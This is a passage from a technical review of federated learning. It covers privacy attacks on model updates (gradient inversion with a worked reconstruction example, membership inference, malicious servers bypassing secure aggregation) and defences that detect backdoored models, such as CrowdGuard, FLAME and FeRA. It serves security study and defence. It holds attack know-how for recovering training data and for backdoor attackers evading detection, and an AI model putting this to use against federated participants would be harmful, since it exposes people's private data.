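This is only an estimate once a participant has taken several training steps, because the probabilities change between steps. But *SoK* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a critical review of attacks that reconstruct training data, reports that existing methods can infer from one or several batches how many examples of each class a participant has.

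DeepSight's detection signal comes from these same output neurons, so it is also an estimate of a participant's labels. Its good results support the second premise, because they show that finished local models still contain information about those labels.

How sensitive the information is depends on the participant. A hospital's mix of diagnoses describes thousands of patients together, but a phone usually has one owner. If the model predicts the next word, the labels are the words that owner typed. Du and colleagues give a user's purchase history as another example of labels that are themselves sensitive.

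### Membership and properties

Membership inference is an attack that tests whether a particular record was in the training data. The inspector must already have the record, so the attack reveals a fact about a known person. If a hospital trained only on cancer patients, a positive result reveals that the person was diagnosed with cancer.

*Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz, 2023) describes two earlier attacks of this kind. One relies on the embedding layer of a text model, which stores a separate list of weights for each word. In a simple case, training changes only the lists for words that occur in the data, so the update shows which words the participant used. The other attack feeds a record through each local model and collects the final outputs, hidden-layer outputs, losses and gradients. A separate neural network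 then uses these to predict whether the record was in the training set. Process analysis uses much of the same information to look for backdoors.

Property inference concerns the dataset as a whole. An inspector might use it to find out whether the dataset includes people from a certain group, even if the model's task has nothing to do with that group. Kerkouche and colleagues note that companies training a model together often want to keep all information about their data confidential, not only individual records.

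### How a gradient exposes its input

Gradient inversion goes further and reconstructs training examples. If a participant takes a single training step, its update is the gradient multiplied by minus the learning rate. A server that knows the learning rate can work out the gradient, then search for data that would have produced it. Du and colleagues write the search in roughly this form:

minimise D(∇ℓ(x, y), g) + αR(x) over x

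Here g is the participant's gradient, ∇ℓ(x, y) is the gradient that guessed inputs x with labels y would produce, and D measures the distance between them. R(x) penalises implausible guesses, such as noisy images, and α weights this penalty. The server starts with random inputs and adjusts them until the gradients nearly match. It often infers the labels beforehand, which makes the search easier.

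Some models don't even require a search. Suppose a neuron in the first layer computes z = ⟨w, x⟩ + b from the input x, and let c be the rate at which the loss changes with z. The chain rule gives

∂ℓ/∂w = c·x and ∂ℓ/∂b = c

Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives x, as long as c isn't zero. For example, if a patient's record is (0.2, 0.7, 0.5) and c is −0.4, the weight gradients are −0.08, −0.28 and −0.20, and the bias gradient is −0.4. Dividing the first three numbers by the fourth gives back the record. Scaling or clipping the whole update multiplies all four by the same factor, so the division still recovers the record.

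With several examples in a batch, the division gives only a weighted mixture of them. But many networks use the ReLU activation, which outputs zero if z is negative. An example that leaves a neuron at zero adds nothing to its gradient, so if only one example in the batch activates the neuron, the division still gives that example exactly. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) extends this by subtracting the contribution of each recovered example, which can make others recoverable. In the paper's tests, a server that only observed honest training recovered 94 to 100% of the images in batches of up to 128 photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection.

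That result requires a fully connected first layer and a participant who takes only one training step. Most image classifiers start with convolutional layers, which apply small filters across the picture. But networks for tables of numbers often start with a fully connected layer, and the same attack recovered a complete batch of 64 table rows. The attack is therefore a greater risk when hospitals and banks train on such tables than when phones train on photographs.

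### Batch size and local training steps

Many gradient inversion attacks work well in the laboratory because the participant trains on a few small pictures for a single step. Du and colleagues tested such attacks under more ordinary conditions and concluded that gradient inversion is a limited threat and easy to defend against.

Participants usually take many training steps before they reply. The server then sees only the model it sent out and the one it got back, and their difference mixes gradients from many intermediate models. The number of steps is

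U = EN/B

where N is the number of examples, B the batch size and E the number of passes through the data. A participant with 5,000 pictures, batches of 50 and two passes takes 200 steps.

Du and colleagues increased the number of steps for batches of four CIFAR-10 pictures and eight CIFAR-100 pictures. The table shows how different the reconstructions looked from the originals, measured by LPIPS. Du and colleagues treat a reconstruction that scores above 0.1 as unrecognisable.

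| Dataset and attack | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, direct search | 0.019 | 0.123 | 0.150 | 0.252 |
| CIFAR-10, search with an image generator | 0.075 | 0.095 | 0.155 | 0.198 |
| CIFAR-100, direct search | 0.005 | 0.040 | 0.117 | 0.227 |
| CIFAR-100, search with an image generator | 0.029 | 0.063 | 0.121 | 0.185 |

By four steps, every attack had failed. In a similar test with small batches, knowing how the participant had trained hardly helped the attacker.

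Researchers at the University of Toronto had set out to design a defence in *Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning*, but they too began to question how serious the threat was in production systems. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also found that taking several local steps makes a search for matching data much less effective.

Newer attacks have weakened this protection without removing it. *Data Leakage in Federated Averaging* already targeted multi-step updates in 2022. *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning* (2026) approximates the path between the two models that the server sees, and reports better reconstructions than earlier methods on CIFAR-100 and FEMNIST. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) studied participants who fine-tune a small set of added weights in a large image model. One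 of its attacks worked better with more local steps, contrary to the trend in the table. But each participant had only 16 pictures and took two to eight steps, whereas a hospital might train on thousands of scans.

Larger batches also make a search harder. Guo and colleagues prove a bound on the reconstruction error in which one term grows with the square root of the batch size times the number of values per image, so quadrupling the batch size doubles that term. The proof assumes a well-behaved search problem with a single best solution, which deep networks rarely provide, so the bound indicates the trend but doesn't guarantee privacy. Du and colleagues found in their experiments that attacks worked well with fewer than 30 images smaller than 64 × 64 pixels, and struggled with larger batches or images.

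Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) reply in *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks* that earlier attacks failed because their search methods were poor, not because the gradient lacked the information. Their survey of practical systems found typical batch sizes of 16 to 64, and they report good reconstructions in that range with pretrained models and medical images. Their attacker follows the protocol and has no extra information about the participants' data.

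Both sides could be right about the conditions they tested. Fan and colleagues show that ordinary batch sizes alone don't protect participants enough, while Du and colleagues give good reasons to think that many local steps on a large dataset protect individual pictures from the attacks they tested. According to *SPEAR++* (2025), it is "poorly understood" when these attacks pose a realistic threat. The sceptics' evidence is about reconstructing examples. It doesn't show that the mix of labels stays private, and DeepSight depends on that mix remaining visible.

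### Model size and the stage of training

A larger model's gradient gives an attacker more information, because each weight provides one equation about the unknown data. Du and colleagues prove that if a model has fewer weights than the batch has input values, some different batch produces exactly the same gradient. For example, a batch of 64 colour images of 128 × 128 pixels contains about 3.1 million values. If the model has two million weights, an attacker could not tell from the gradient alone which of the matching batches was real, even with a perfect search, although knowing what photographs look like might help.

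Reconstruction can be difficult even with enough weights, because it also depends on how the network is arranged. For the image classifier GoogleNet, Du and colleagues got a recognisable reconstruction from one block with 2.27% of the weights (LPIPS of 0.088), but not from the complete gradient (0.205), which was harder to match. Inspecting only a few layers may therefore do little to protect privacy, since a small part of an update may reveal as much about the data as the whole.

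Restricting inspection to the end of training looks more promising. Du and colleagues trained nine image models for 100 rounds each and found that reconstruction worked only in the early rounds, failing after about 15 rounds for one model. Backdoors last longest if attackers insert them near the end of training, so a server could inspect only the later updates.

That plan depends on late updates remaining safe. *Cracking Federated Privacy* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports detailed reconstructions on four datasets throughout training. Leakage can also accumulate, since a server that inspects the same participants for months has much more material than one that attacks a single update. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists attacks that combine several rounds among recent developments, along with attacks on large batches and on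 text.

Participants can also make their updates less precise before sending them. Du and colleagues found that storing each number with only two bits stopped the reconstruction attacks they tested and, in one experiment, lowered accuracy by at most five percentage points. They did not test whether a server could still detect a backdoor in these updates. Some inspection might still work, since one check in AlignIns uses only the signs of the largest changes.

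### A server that changes the model

The attacks so far assume a server that follows the rules but tries to learn what it can from the updates. A dishonest server can send out a model designed to make updates reveal more. *ARES* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this by changing the weights of an ordinary network but not its architecture. It compares this attack with passive ones, including that of Fan and colleagues, on a four-layer image network.

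The table gives reconstruction quality in decibels (PSNR). At 20 decibels, the typical error is a tenth of the full brightness range. Above about 59 decibels, it is smaller than the rounding error in an ordinary digital photograph.

| Batch size | ImageNet, passive attack of Fan and colleagues | ImageNet, dishonest server | Skin lesions, passive attack of Fan and colleagues | Skin lesions, dishonest server |
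|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 19.1 | 104.9 | 15.3 | 120.9 |
| 64 | 19.0 | 90.7 | 22.2 | 70.0 |
| 256 | Failed | 41.6 | Failed | 37.7 |

The dishonest server recovered the images almost perfectly with batches of 32 or 64. Gong and colleagues also report that the attack worked after several passes through the local data, though that test used batches of only eight images.

Participants can defend themselves against a malicious server by checking the model before they train on it. In *Hear No Evil*, Wang and Li (2025) argue that a server's attacks cannot be both highly effective and hard to notice. If the server adds a layer, standard software reports an error or ignores the layer. Weights that the server changes by hand often show regular patterns that honest training would not produce. The SEER attack avoids such patterns by training the malicious weights, and can extract a picture from a batch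 of 512. But Wang and Li found that it depends on batch normalisation, a component that federated systems often avoid, and on participants taking only one training step.

*On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) likewise reports that participants can detect newer attacks from improbable weights or from unusual changes in loss and gradients. Both papers appeared before *ARES*, so neither tested its attack. The attack's weights are far from those of an honestly trained model, which should make it easier to detect if participants run a detector.

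A server that attacks its participants is a poor choice to inspect their updates, so the more relevant risk for process analysis is that someone breaks into an honest operator's server. If the server keeps individual updates for inspection, the intruder gets those too.

### What sums still reveal

Secure aggregation makes training data harder to reconstruct because the summed update mixes the data of everyone in the round. If 100 participants each train on a batch of 32 examples, the server would have to reconstruct examples from a combined batch of 3,200. The summed update can still leak information about participants' data, even though the individual updates are hidden.

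Kerkouche and colleagues exploit differences in who takes part in each round. Suppose A and B together raise a weight by 5 thousandths, B and C by 7, and A and C by 6. If each participant contributes the same amount every time, the attacker can calculate from these sums that A contributes 2, B 3 and C 4. Real contributions vary from round to round, so the attacker must estimate them statistically from many rounds.

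In each round, the method uses a separate dataset to learn a few features of an update that indicate whether a certain record was in the training data. It then estimates only these features for each participant from the sums, which gives less noisy results than estimating millions of weights and searching them for the same evidence. The attacker can be the server, or a participant who knows who took part in each round. The attacker always follows the protocol, so nobody can detect the attack.

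The attack works only if the group changes between rounds. If the same five hospitals take part in every round, each sum includes all five updates, and the attacker can't use the sums to separate them.

The same technique can identify participants who sabotage training, which makes it an exception to the first premise. Kerkouche and colleagues tested this only for untargeted attacks, which should leave a clearer trace than a backdoor. The conflict remains, because a server that can attribute sabotage to one participant from summed updates can use the same calculation to attribute private information.

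A dishonest server can also bypass secure aggregation by sending each participant a different model, which lets it separate their contributions in the sum. Gong and colleagues did this with ten participants and a combined batch of 640 images, and still achieved 51.9 decibels. Kerkouche and colleagues point out that cryptographic protocols can prevent such manipulation of the shared model, but require more computation.

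### Who sees the update

Without secure aggregation, the server sees every update individually, but participants normally see only the successive global models. The difference between two successive models is an average of the participants' updates, which protects each participant well in a round with 100 phones but much less in a round with five hospitals. Each hospital can subtract its own update and learn the sum of the other four. If four hospitals work together, they learn the fifth's update exactly, and secure aggregation can't prevent this because they need only the total and their own updates.

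Some validation defences, such as that of Zhao and colleagues, also show participants one another's local models. Other participants may be more dangerous inspectors than the server, because they have similar data. Du and colleagues note that an attacker who knows the distribution of the data can train an image generator to improve reconstructions. For example, a participating hospital may have many more brain scans to train a generator on than a technology company that runs the server.

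Participants may also fear each other more than the server. A bank might trust a neutral operator to inspect its updates but not want a rival to learn which loans it makes. The third premise therefore depends on what the inspector receives. Enclaves and encrypted checks, which later sections cover, are meant to give the inspector a verdict on each update instead of the update itself.

### Whether an update is personal data

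Data-protection law applies to updates if they contain information about identifiable people. The Spanish data protection agency (AEPD) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) warn against assuming that updates are anonymous in *Tech Dispatch Federated Learning* (2025). The organisation responsible has to assess for each system whether anyone could use what the participants exchange to extract information about a person in the training data.

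The agencies expect that reconstructing the original data "will not be straightforward and in most cases may not be possible". They also discuss membership inference. Learning that a known patient was in a dataset reveals something about that patient, even if nobody can reconstruct the scan. The mix of labels could be personal data when it comes from one person's phone but not when it comes from a large hospital. The document doesn't settle the legal question, because it is a technical description and not an official policy position of the EDPS.

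Guidance from the UK's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit is similar. *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024) presents a regulator's perspective and lists an attacker who observes a single participant's update among the risks organisations should assess. It advises organisations to combine federated learning with other privacy technologies if they find that the exchanged information could expose identifiable people.

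Inspecting for backdoors makes that assessment harder because it creates a reason to collect and examine individual updates. The AEPD and EDPS recommend analysing updates for statistical outliers to stop poisoning. They also recommend secure aggregation for confidentiality, but don't mention that it would hide the individual updates the outlier analysis needs. Trusted execution environments, which they also recommend for confidentiality, could in principle protect the updates while still allowing the analysis.

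## Watching the hidden layers, and doing it inside protected hardware

A defender who has a complete local model can run ordinary data through it and read each hidden layer's output. These outputs give more information than the final predictions, and they show what a weight change does as well as how large it is. But the same access lets a curious server infer labels or reconstruct pictures. CrowdGuard, a defence by Rieger and colleagues, therefore inspects the models inside enclaves, where neither the server's operator nor the other participants can read them.

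### Why a backdoor may show up inside a model

A prediction is a coarse summary of what a network computes. If one model scores a picture 9 for "car" and 2 for "bird", and another scores it 6 and 5, both predict "car". Even in a small image classifier, the hidden layers produce tens of thousands of numbers per picture, and these can differ a lot without changing the prediction.

CrowdGuard assumes that an attacker can keep the predictions on ordinary inputs unchanged, but can't avoid changing how some neurons in the deeper layers behave. For example, a neuron that has become more sensitive to racing stripes might also respond slightly more strongly to a radiator grille. As in BaFFLe, the validators therefore don't need pictures that contain the trigger.

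An attacker could defeat this inspection by leaving the layers' outputs on ordinary inputs unchanged. The theorem of Wang and colleagues shows that this is possible in principle, but only for examples the attacker has. The outputs can still change on a validator's pictures, so the inspection is most likely to fail when the attacker's data closely resembles the validators'.

Even if the hidden activity changes, the change may not stand out, because honest models trained on different data also differ internally. *Defending the Edge* (Obioma, Sun and Mustafa, 2025) plots how far participants' models have shifted the internal outputs for a set of pictures, and the malicious models lie among the honest ones. The paper also shows that an attacker can make a malicious model more similar to honest ones on a standard measure of similarity between two networks' internal outputs. The defender therefore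 needs a measurement that separates the traces of a backdoor from ordinary differences between participants.

### How CrowdGuard compares the models

In CrowdGuard, every participant in a round validates all the local models on its own data. For each picture, local model and layer, it does the following:

1. It measures the distance d between the layer's output in the local model and in the global model.
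2. It measures the same distance for its own local model, d_own, and calculates the ratio r = d/d_own.
3. It subtracts 1 from the ratio and squares the result, but keeps the sign.
4. It averages the results over all its pictures of the same class.

The validator compares other models with its own, which it knows to be honest. Suppose that at some layer the output of the validator's model is 0.20 away from the global model's, another honest model's is 0.22 away, and a malicious model's is 0.30 away. The ratios to the validator's distance are 1.1 and 1.5, and the third step turns them into 0.01 and 0.25. The malicious model's distance exceeds the validator's by five times as much as the other honest model's does, but its score is 25 times as high.

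The validator does this once with Euclidean distance, which also detects changes in an output's size alone, and once with cosine distance, which detects changes in its direction. The network in the CIFAR-10 tests has six layer outputs, so a validator with pictures of all ten classes gets 60 numbers per model for each kind of distance. Rieger and colleagues include every layer because an attacker could otherwise hide the backdoor in unchecked layers.

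Principal component analysis, a standard way of summarising data, then reduces each model's numbers to a single score, the weighted sum on which the models differ most. In the experiments, this score captured more than 65% of the variation between models, and usually more than 80%.

The next step assumes that most of the models are honest, so the median score should belong to an honest one. If all the models are honest, the scores above the median should scatter in the same way as those below it. The validator compares the means, variances and whole distributions of the two sides, using a separate test for each at the 1% significance level. It also applies two rules to detect single outliers, which may hardly affect a mean or a variance.

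If any of these checks finds something unusual, the validator divides the models into two clusters by score and removes the smaller one. It then recalculates the scores and tests again, until the checks find nothing unusual. Repeating this matters when malicious models differ from one another. For example, if most scores lie between −1 and 1, two are near 4 and one is near 15, the first split probably removes only the model near 15, and the two near 4 stand out once it is gone.

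A single validator will sometimes remove honest models. If twenty honest models have normally distributed scores, one of the outlier rules, the box-plot rule, flags at least one of them more than 10% of the time. CrowdGuard depends on the vote to correct such mistakes.

### Combining the votes

Each participant sends the server a list with one vote per model. If the server counted the votes for each model separately, one honest participant's mistake could let a malicious model through. With 9 malicious participants among 20, a majority against a malicious model requires the votes of all 11 honest participants. If one of them misses it, only 10 of the 20 vote to reject it.

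CrowdGuard's server compares whole lists instead. It divides them into two clusters and discards the smaller one, which removes the lists of malicious participants who vote very differently from the honest majority. It then adopts the most common list in the larger cluster, so a list containing an honest participant's isolated mistake no longer affects the result.

Rieger and colleagues tested this in a case where malicious participants voted to accept every model and one honest participant missed one malicious model. Majority voting caught eight of the nine malicious models, and the clustering caught all nine. When two honest participants each made a mistake, majority voting caught seven and the clustering still caught all nine.

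### What the tests found

The tests used CIFAR-10 and MNIST. By default, 9 of the 20 participants (45%) were malicious, and each participant had 2,560 pictures. Each participant's pictures were all of one class, which is about as uneven as data can be. The attacker used a semantic backdoor and trained the malicious models to stay close to the global model.

The table gives the results of one training round on CIFAR-10. Without an attack, main-task accuracy would have been 62.0%.

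| Defence | Backdoor accuracy | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 61.5% |
| Krum | 100% | 63.8% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0% | 10.0% |
| FoolsGold | 0% | 10.0% |
| CrowdGuard | 0% | 62.0% |

The median and FoolsGold stopped the backdoor but left the global model no more accurate than random guessing. CrowdGuard removed all nine malicious models and no benign ones, so the global model was as accurate as without an attack.

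Rieger and colleagues then varied the unevenness of the data, the share of malicious participants, the type of backdoor and the attacker's training, one at a time. In one test, 49 of 100 participants were malicious. In another, ten participants each had a different class to themselves, so no honest model had a counterpart with similar data. CrowdGuard identified every model correctly in all these tests, and also in the less mature model on which BaFFLe had failed.

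The only exception was the first round of training from a random start. According to the paper's text, CrowdGuard accepted all models in that round, including the malicious ones, but the results table contradicts this and shows every model rejected. Backdoor accuracy stayed at zero, which the text attributes to the large changes that all models undergo in the first round. Detection was perfect from the next round on.

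Perfect scores in dozens of settings are strong evidence that the method works against this kind of attack. They are weaker evidence that it works on other tasks, because nearly all the settings are variations on one experiment with small photographs. MNIST's handwritten digits are even easier, and neither dataset resembles medical scans or text.

The researchers also tested the defence against two attackers who knew about it. One kept the malicious model's weights close to the global model's. The other first trained an honest model, recorded its hidden-layer outputs, and then trained the malicious model to reproduce them. Both failed, and the second was easier to detect than the first. Rieger and colleagues explain that an attacker can match hidden-layer outputs only on its own data, not on the other participants' data. If the malicious model imitates the honest one too closely, the backdoor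 becomes so weak that averaging removes it.

This explanation fits the default setup well, because a participant with pictures of one class knows almost nothing about the other nine. A harder test would give the attacker data similar to everyone else's and have it match the hidden layers on that data. Hospitals that treat similar patients might have data this similar.

### Sending models to other participants

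CrowdGuard sends each local model to every other participant as well as to the server. With 20 participants, each model has 19 additional recipients, and any of them might attempt gradient inversion or membership inference.

Enclaves are supposed to solve this problem. *ExclaveFL* (2024), a design for auditable federated learning, describes how they isolate code and data in memory so that even the machine's administrator or operating system can't read or change them. Enclaves also support remote attestation, which lets someone elsewhere check what an enclave is running. The processor takes a fingerprint of the enclave's contents and signs it with a key held in the hardware. That person then verifies the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the expected code. If someone had added a line that saves the models to disk, the fingerprints would differ.

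CrowdGuard needs an enclave at the server and one at each participant. A round then works as follows:

1. Each participant starts its enclave and loads its private data into it. The server verifies the participants' enclaves, and the participants verify the server's.
2. Participants train their local models and send them, encrypted, to the server's enclave.
3. The server's enclave sends the models, again encrypted, to the participants' enclaves.
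4. These run the comparisons and return only the votes.
5. The server's enclave combines the votes, removes the rejected models, averages the rest and releases the new global model.

The server's operator sees only the average, as with secure aggregation, but the code in the enclave can still inspect each model. This removes the conflict between inspection and confidentiality, as long as the enclaves are secure. Attestation also prevents fake validation requests that could reveal a validator's data.

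CrowdGuard doesn't address what participants can still learn from the new global model by subtracting their own updates.

### What the protection costs

Rieger and colleagues measured how long one participant needs to validate 20 models. The table gives the average time in seconds.

| Step | In an enclave | Ordinary processor | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving the models | 4.0 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
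| Running them on the data | 19.7 | 10.5 | 4.8 |
| Comparing the outputs | 5.5 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Total | 29.5 | 18.1 | 12.8 |

Attestation took a tenth of a second. Validation was about 60% slower in the enclave than on the same processor without one, and most of the extra time was spent running the models. Some newer GPUs might reduce this slowdown, since *ExclaveFL* notes that Nvidia's H100 extends the protected area from the processor to the GPU.

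Half a minute is short compared with the time organisations spend on training. The number of participants is a bigger obstacle. Since every participant receives every other model, 20 participants need 380 transfers per round and 100 need 9,900. Rieger and colleagues designed CrowdGuard mainly for small groups of institutions. Many phones have protected hardware, but their manufacturers restrict who can use it.

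In a larger group, only some of the participants could act as validators, but then most of the validators might by chance be malicious. If the server picks 50 validators from 1,000 participants, a malicious majority is extremely unlikely when 20% of the participants are malicious, but happens about 5% of the time when 40% are.

### What enclaves leave open

Attestation verifies the code in an enclave but not the data that its owner feeds into it. A malicious participant can load manipulated pictures, and the genuine CrowdGuard code will then produce false votes. The enclaves keep the models confidential. Only the clustering of votes protects against falsified validation, and it requires an honest majority.

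Data can also leak from an enclave through side channels, such as the timing of its operations or its pattern of memory use. Rieger and colleagues exclude these attacks from their threat model. They argue that models are large and such leaks reveal less than 100 bytes per second. At that rate, a model with two million weights of four bytes each would take about 22 hours to extract. But a typical encryption key has only 32 bytes and could leak in under a second. They acknowledge that someone with the right key could read the models in transit or pass off an ordinary program as an enclave.

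Physical access is a particular problem for CrowdGuard, which places enclaves on the participants' own premises. A malicious hospital that wants to read the other hospitals' models has unlimited time alone with its machine. In 2025, researchers disclosed two practical attacks that require attaching a device to a machine's memory. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), both exploit the fact that current enclaves always encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way, and fixing this requires changes to the processor. *TEE Anchor* adds that machines in closely guarded data centres are harder to attack.

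The participants must also trust the manufacturer, because attestation depends on secrets in the hardware. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports extracting such a root secret from one generation of AMD's server processors using software alone. Intel, which sells processors with enclaves, helped fund CrowdGuard. The funding doesn't affect the detection results, which don't depend on the hardware, but CrowdGuard's assumption that enclaves are trustworthy deserves more scrutiny than the paper gives it.

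### Enclaves in real systems

Companies already use enclaves for federated learning, but mostly for purposes other than detecting backdoors. Google's design, published in *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024), proposed running the server's work in enclaves with open-source code, so that users would not have to trust the company operating the service. At the end of 2025, Google was using the system mainly for statistics, such as finding words missing from its Gboard keyboard's vocabulary, according to *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025). That guide described model training in enclaves as a promising prospect.

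By September 2026, Google was training Gboard's language models this way. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which enclaves in Google's data centres do the training that phones used to do. The phones upload encrypted training data. Before uploading, a phone checks a public log for the exact program that may process its data. A key service, which also runs in enclaves, releases the decryption keys only to that program. Unlike in the original form of federated learning, the data leave the phone, but the design is meant to keep Google from reading them.

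The change had practical advantages. For a Japanese language model, the old system used data from 8.5 million phones over 38 days of training. The new one collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. Google has so far trained models with up to 10 million weights with the new system, which is small by current standards.

This system also limits what a dishonest participant can do. Participants no longer submit models, so they can't scale up an update or shape the weights to get past a defence, but they can still upload malicious training data. Google's training adds noise to meet a mathematical limit on how much any one phone's data can affect the result, which should make it harder for a few phones to plant a backdoor. Many phones working together could still try, especially with a rare trigger. Daly and colleagues do not present the system as a defence against backdoors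 and describe no check for them.

Other companies divide the work differently. Meta's Papaya system trains on the phones and uses Intel enclaves only to combine the updates. Intel's OpenFL can run the training itself in enclaves at the participants, so that the server can verify which training code produced an update before accepting it. This prevents participants from submitting weights they made by hand, but they can still train on falsified data. When Rieger and colleagues published CrowdGuard, they were adding it to OpenFL, which would have combined verified training with an inspection of the resulting models.

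### Inspection by the server alone

In two methods from 2025, the server runs the local models on a small dataset of its own instead of sending them to participants, so participants have no votes to falsify. Both methods depend on the disputed assumption that a server may hold data.

Zhang and colleagues use 100 test examples per class, or 1,000 pictures for CIFAR-10. For each local model, the server calculates the cosine distance between the outputs for every pair of pictures. The resulting table of 499,500 distances describes how the model groups the pictures. An honest model might place dogs close to cats and far from ships. A model that has learned to call some cars birds may place cars and birds closer together than other models do, even if it still classifies all 1,000 pictures correctly.

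The server then measures the difference between each pair of tables as one minus their correlation, and uses the Local Outlier Factor, as BaFFLe's validators do, to find isolated models. By default it removes models with a factor above 1.5, recalculates the factors for the rest and repeats. Removing the most conspicuous malicious models exposes others that had looked normal because their neighbours were also malicious.

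Zhang and colleagues tested this with 10 participants, up to 4 of them malicious, on three image datasets and two text datasets. With evenly divided data, the method missed no malicious participants and wrongly flagged 1.4% of the honest ones. With unevenly divided data, it missed 0.6% and wrongly flagged 1.6%. When 40% of participants attacked continuously, backdoor accuracy was at most 2.6% for images and 4.9% for text. The method also detected every attempt to plant the backdoors triggered by green cars, racing stripes and striped walls, which an accuracy test could hardly have detected.

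These tests were easier than CrowdGuard's in one respect, because the uneven data were only moderately so (α = 0.9). The method also needs a limit on how much honest participants normally differ, which Zhang and colleagues set from the early rounds of training. They assume that attackers will wait until later, when backdoors last longer. An attacker who knew this could submit unusual models early to raise the limit. Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker who imitates honest models closely enough will have too little effect on the global model, but they have not fully tested this.

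FeRA, a defence by Obioma and colleagues, needs only 64 pictures and uses the output of the last hidden layer. It flags models that are too uniform, not outliers. For each picture, the server calculates the shift in that layer's output from the global model to the local one. If training on varied data shifts the outputs for different pictures in different directions, the shifts have a high variance. Obioma and colleagues observed that backdoor training produces less varied shifts, and suggest that this is because a reliable backdoor has to map all trigger inputs to the same narrow region. Along the five directions of greatest variation, malicious models had 68% less variance on average. Obioma and colleagues acknowledge that the theory behind this needs more work.

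Low variance alone isn't enough for FeRA to flag a participant. The participant must meet all three of these conditions:

- the shifts are in the lower half for a combined score of variance and total size;
- the weights are in the lower half for similarity to the global model's weights;
- the weights are in the top 40% for similarity to those of the most similar other participant.

If these scores were unrelated among honest participants, 10% of those participants (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4) would meet all three conditions by chance. FeRA therefore reduces flagged updates to a tenth of their size instead of removing them. A separate check flags models whose shifts vary far more than the median, since attackers who scale up their updates produce that pattern.

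The headline result, which covers only one type of attack, is an average backdoor accuracy of 1.67% on unevenly divided CIFAR-10 data, compared with 91.7% without a defence. Across eight attacks, the average was 1.7% with moderately uneven data (α = 0.5) but 7.6% with extremely uneven data (α = 0.1), and the most successful attack reached 18.7%. An attacker who knew the defence reached 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and less than 0.5% on four other datasets.

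In another attack, the attacker varied the updates so they wouldn't look uniform. The main check failed against it, with backdoor accuracy at 95.5%. The check for excessive variation reduced this to 1.8%, so FeRA's success here depended on the attacker varying the updates too much.

FeRA worked best when it read only the last hidden layer. Backdoor accuracy was 1.4% with that layer, 10.6% with a middle layer, and 92.8% with early, middle and late layers combined. Reading more of a model therefore doesn't automatically improve detection. This result is compatible with CrowdGuard's reason for checking every layer, because the two methods handle multiple layers differently. FeRA joined the outputs of all three layers into one long list before measuring the variance, so the many uninformative numbers could obscure the useful ones. CrowdGuard compares the models layer by layer first.

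The table compares the three methods.

| | Rieger and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Obioma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Participants' own | 100 examples per class at the server | 64 examples at the server |
| What the method reads | All layers | Final outputs | Last hidden layer and weights |
| Who can read each local model | Nobody, if the enclaves hold | Server | Server |
| What happens to suspects | Removed | Removed | Reduced to a tenth |
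| Time per round on CIFAR-10 | 29.5 seconds for 20 models | 5.6 seconds for 10 models | 6.4 seconds for 10 models |

FeRA's data requirement is the easiest to meet. When Obioma and colleagues replaced the 64 CIFAR-10 pictures with pictures from CIFAR-100, which show other kinds of objects, backdoor accuracy rose only from 1.4% to 3.6%. A server could therefore use public images instead of asking participants for data. It is less clear whether this would work for brain scans, since the two collections of photographs are much more like each other than like a scan.

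Neither server-side method protects the local models from the server, which receives them unencrypted. Obioma and colleagues mention that the server could read the hidden layer inside an enclave, but they did not build this. It would take less hardware than CrowdGuard, since only the server would need an enclave. It would also keep participants' models off one another's premises. Participants would still have to trust the server's operator not to physically tamper with the machine.

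## Checking updates without seeing them

Enclaves let a program inspect updates that no person can read, but participants have to trust the chip's manufacturer and anyone with physical access to the machine. Cryptography offers alternatives that need no special hardware. Two servers can jointly run a check on updates that neither can read, or each participant can prove that its hidden update satisfies a rule. A system can also skip these checks and use random noise to limit how much any participant can affect the model. These methods ease the conflict between inspection and privacy, but more thorough checks take more computing resources to run on hidden updates.

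### Filtering, clipping and adding noise

Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLGUARD*, designed a backdoor defence that can also run on hidden updates. They renamed it FLAME for the final version of 2022. It is easiest to understand first as an ordinary defence, in which one server sees everything. In each round the server does the following:

1. It calculates the cosine distance between every pair of updates.
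2. It uses HDBSCAN, the clustering algorithm from DeepSight, to find one cluster that contains more than half of the participants, and removes everyone outside it.
3. It clips updates that are longer than the median, as DeepSight does.
4. It averages the remaining updates and adds the result to the global model.
5. It adds a small random number to every weight of the new global model.

The second step accounts for attackers who plant several different backdoors at once. In one example, 20 participants submitted backdoored models and five others submitted random ones as a distraction. A method that always forms two clusters grouped the backdoored models with the honest ones, because the random models were further from both. FLAME put both the backdoored and the random models outside the majority cluster.

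The third step uses the median because honest updates get shorter as training progresses. On data from smart-home devices, a fixed limit of 0.5 stopped the backdoor but reduced main-task accuracy to zero. A fixed limit of 10 let backdoor accuracy reach 100% when at least 35% of the malicious participants' training data carried the backdoor. Setting the limit to the median stopped the backdoor in every case and kept main-task accuracy high.

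The random numbers in the last step come from a normal distribution with standard deviation

σ = λS

where S is the median length and λ is 0.001 for images and text and 0.01 for network traffic. If the median length is 5, a typical weight in an image model changes by about 0.005. The idea is that noise should blur whatever is left of a weak backdoor.

### What FLAME stops and whom it excludes

Nguyen and colleagues tested the defence on word prediction, CIFAR-10 and malware detection for a smart weather station. The table compares the defence with clipping and noise alone. Main-task accuracy is low for word prediction because the next word is often impossible to guess.

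| | Word prediction | CIFAR-10 | Malware detection |
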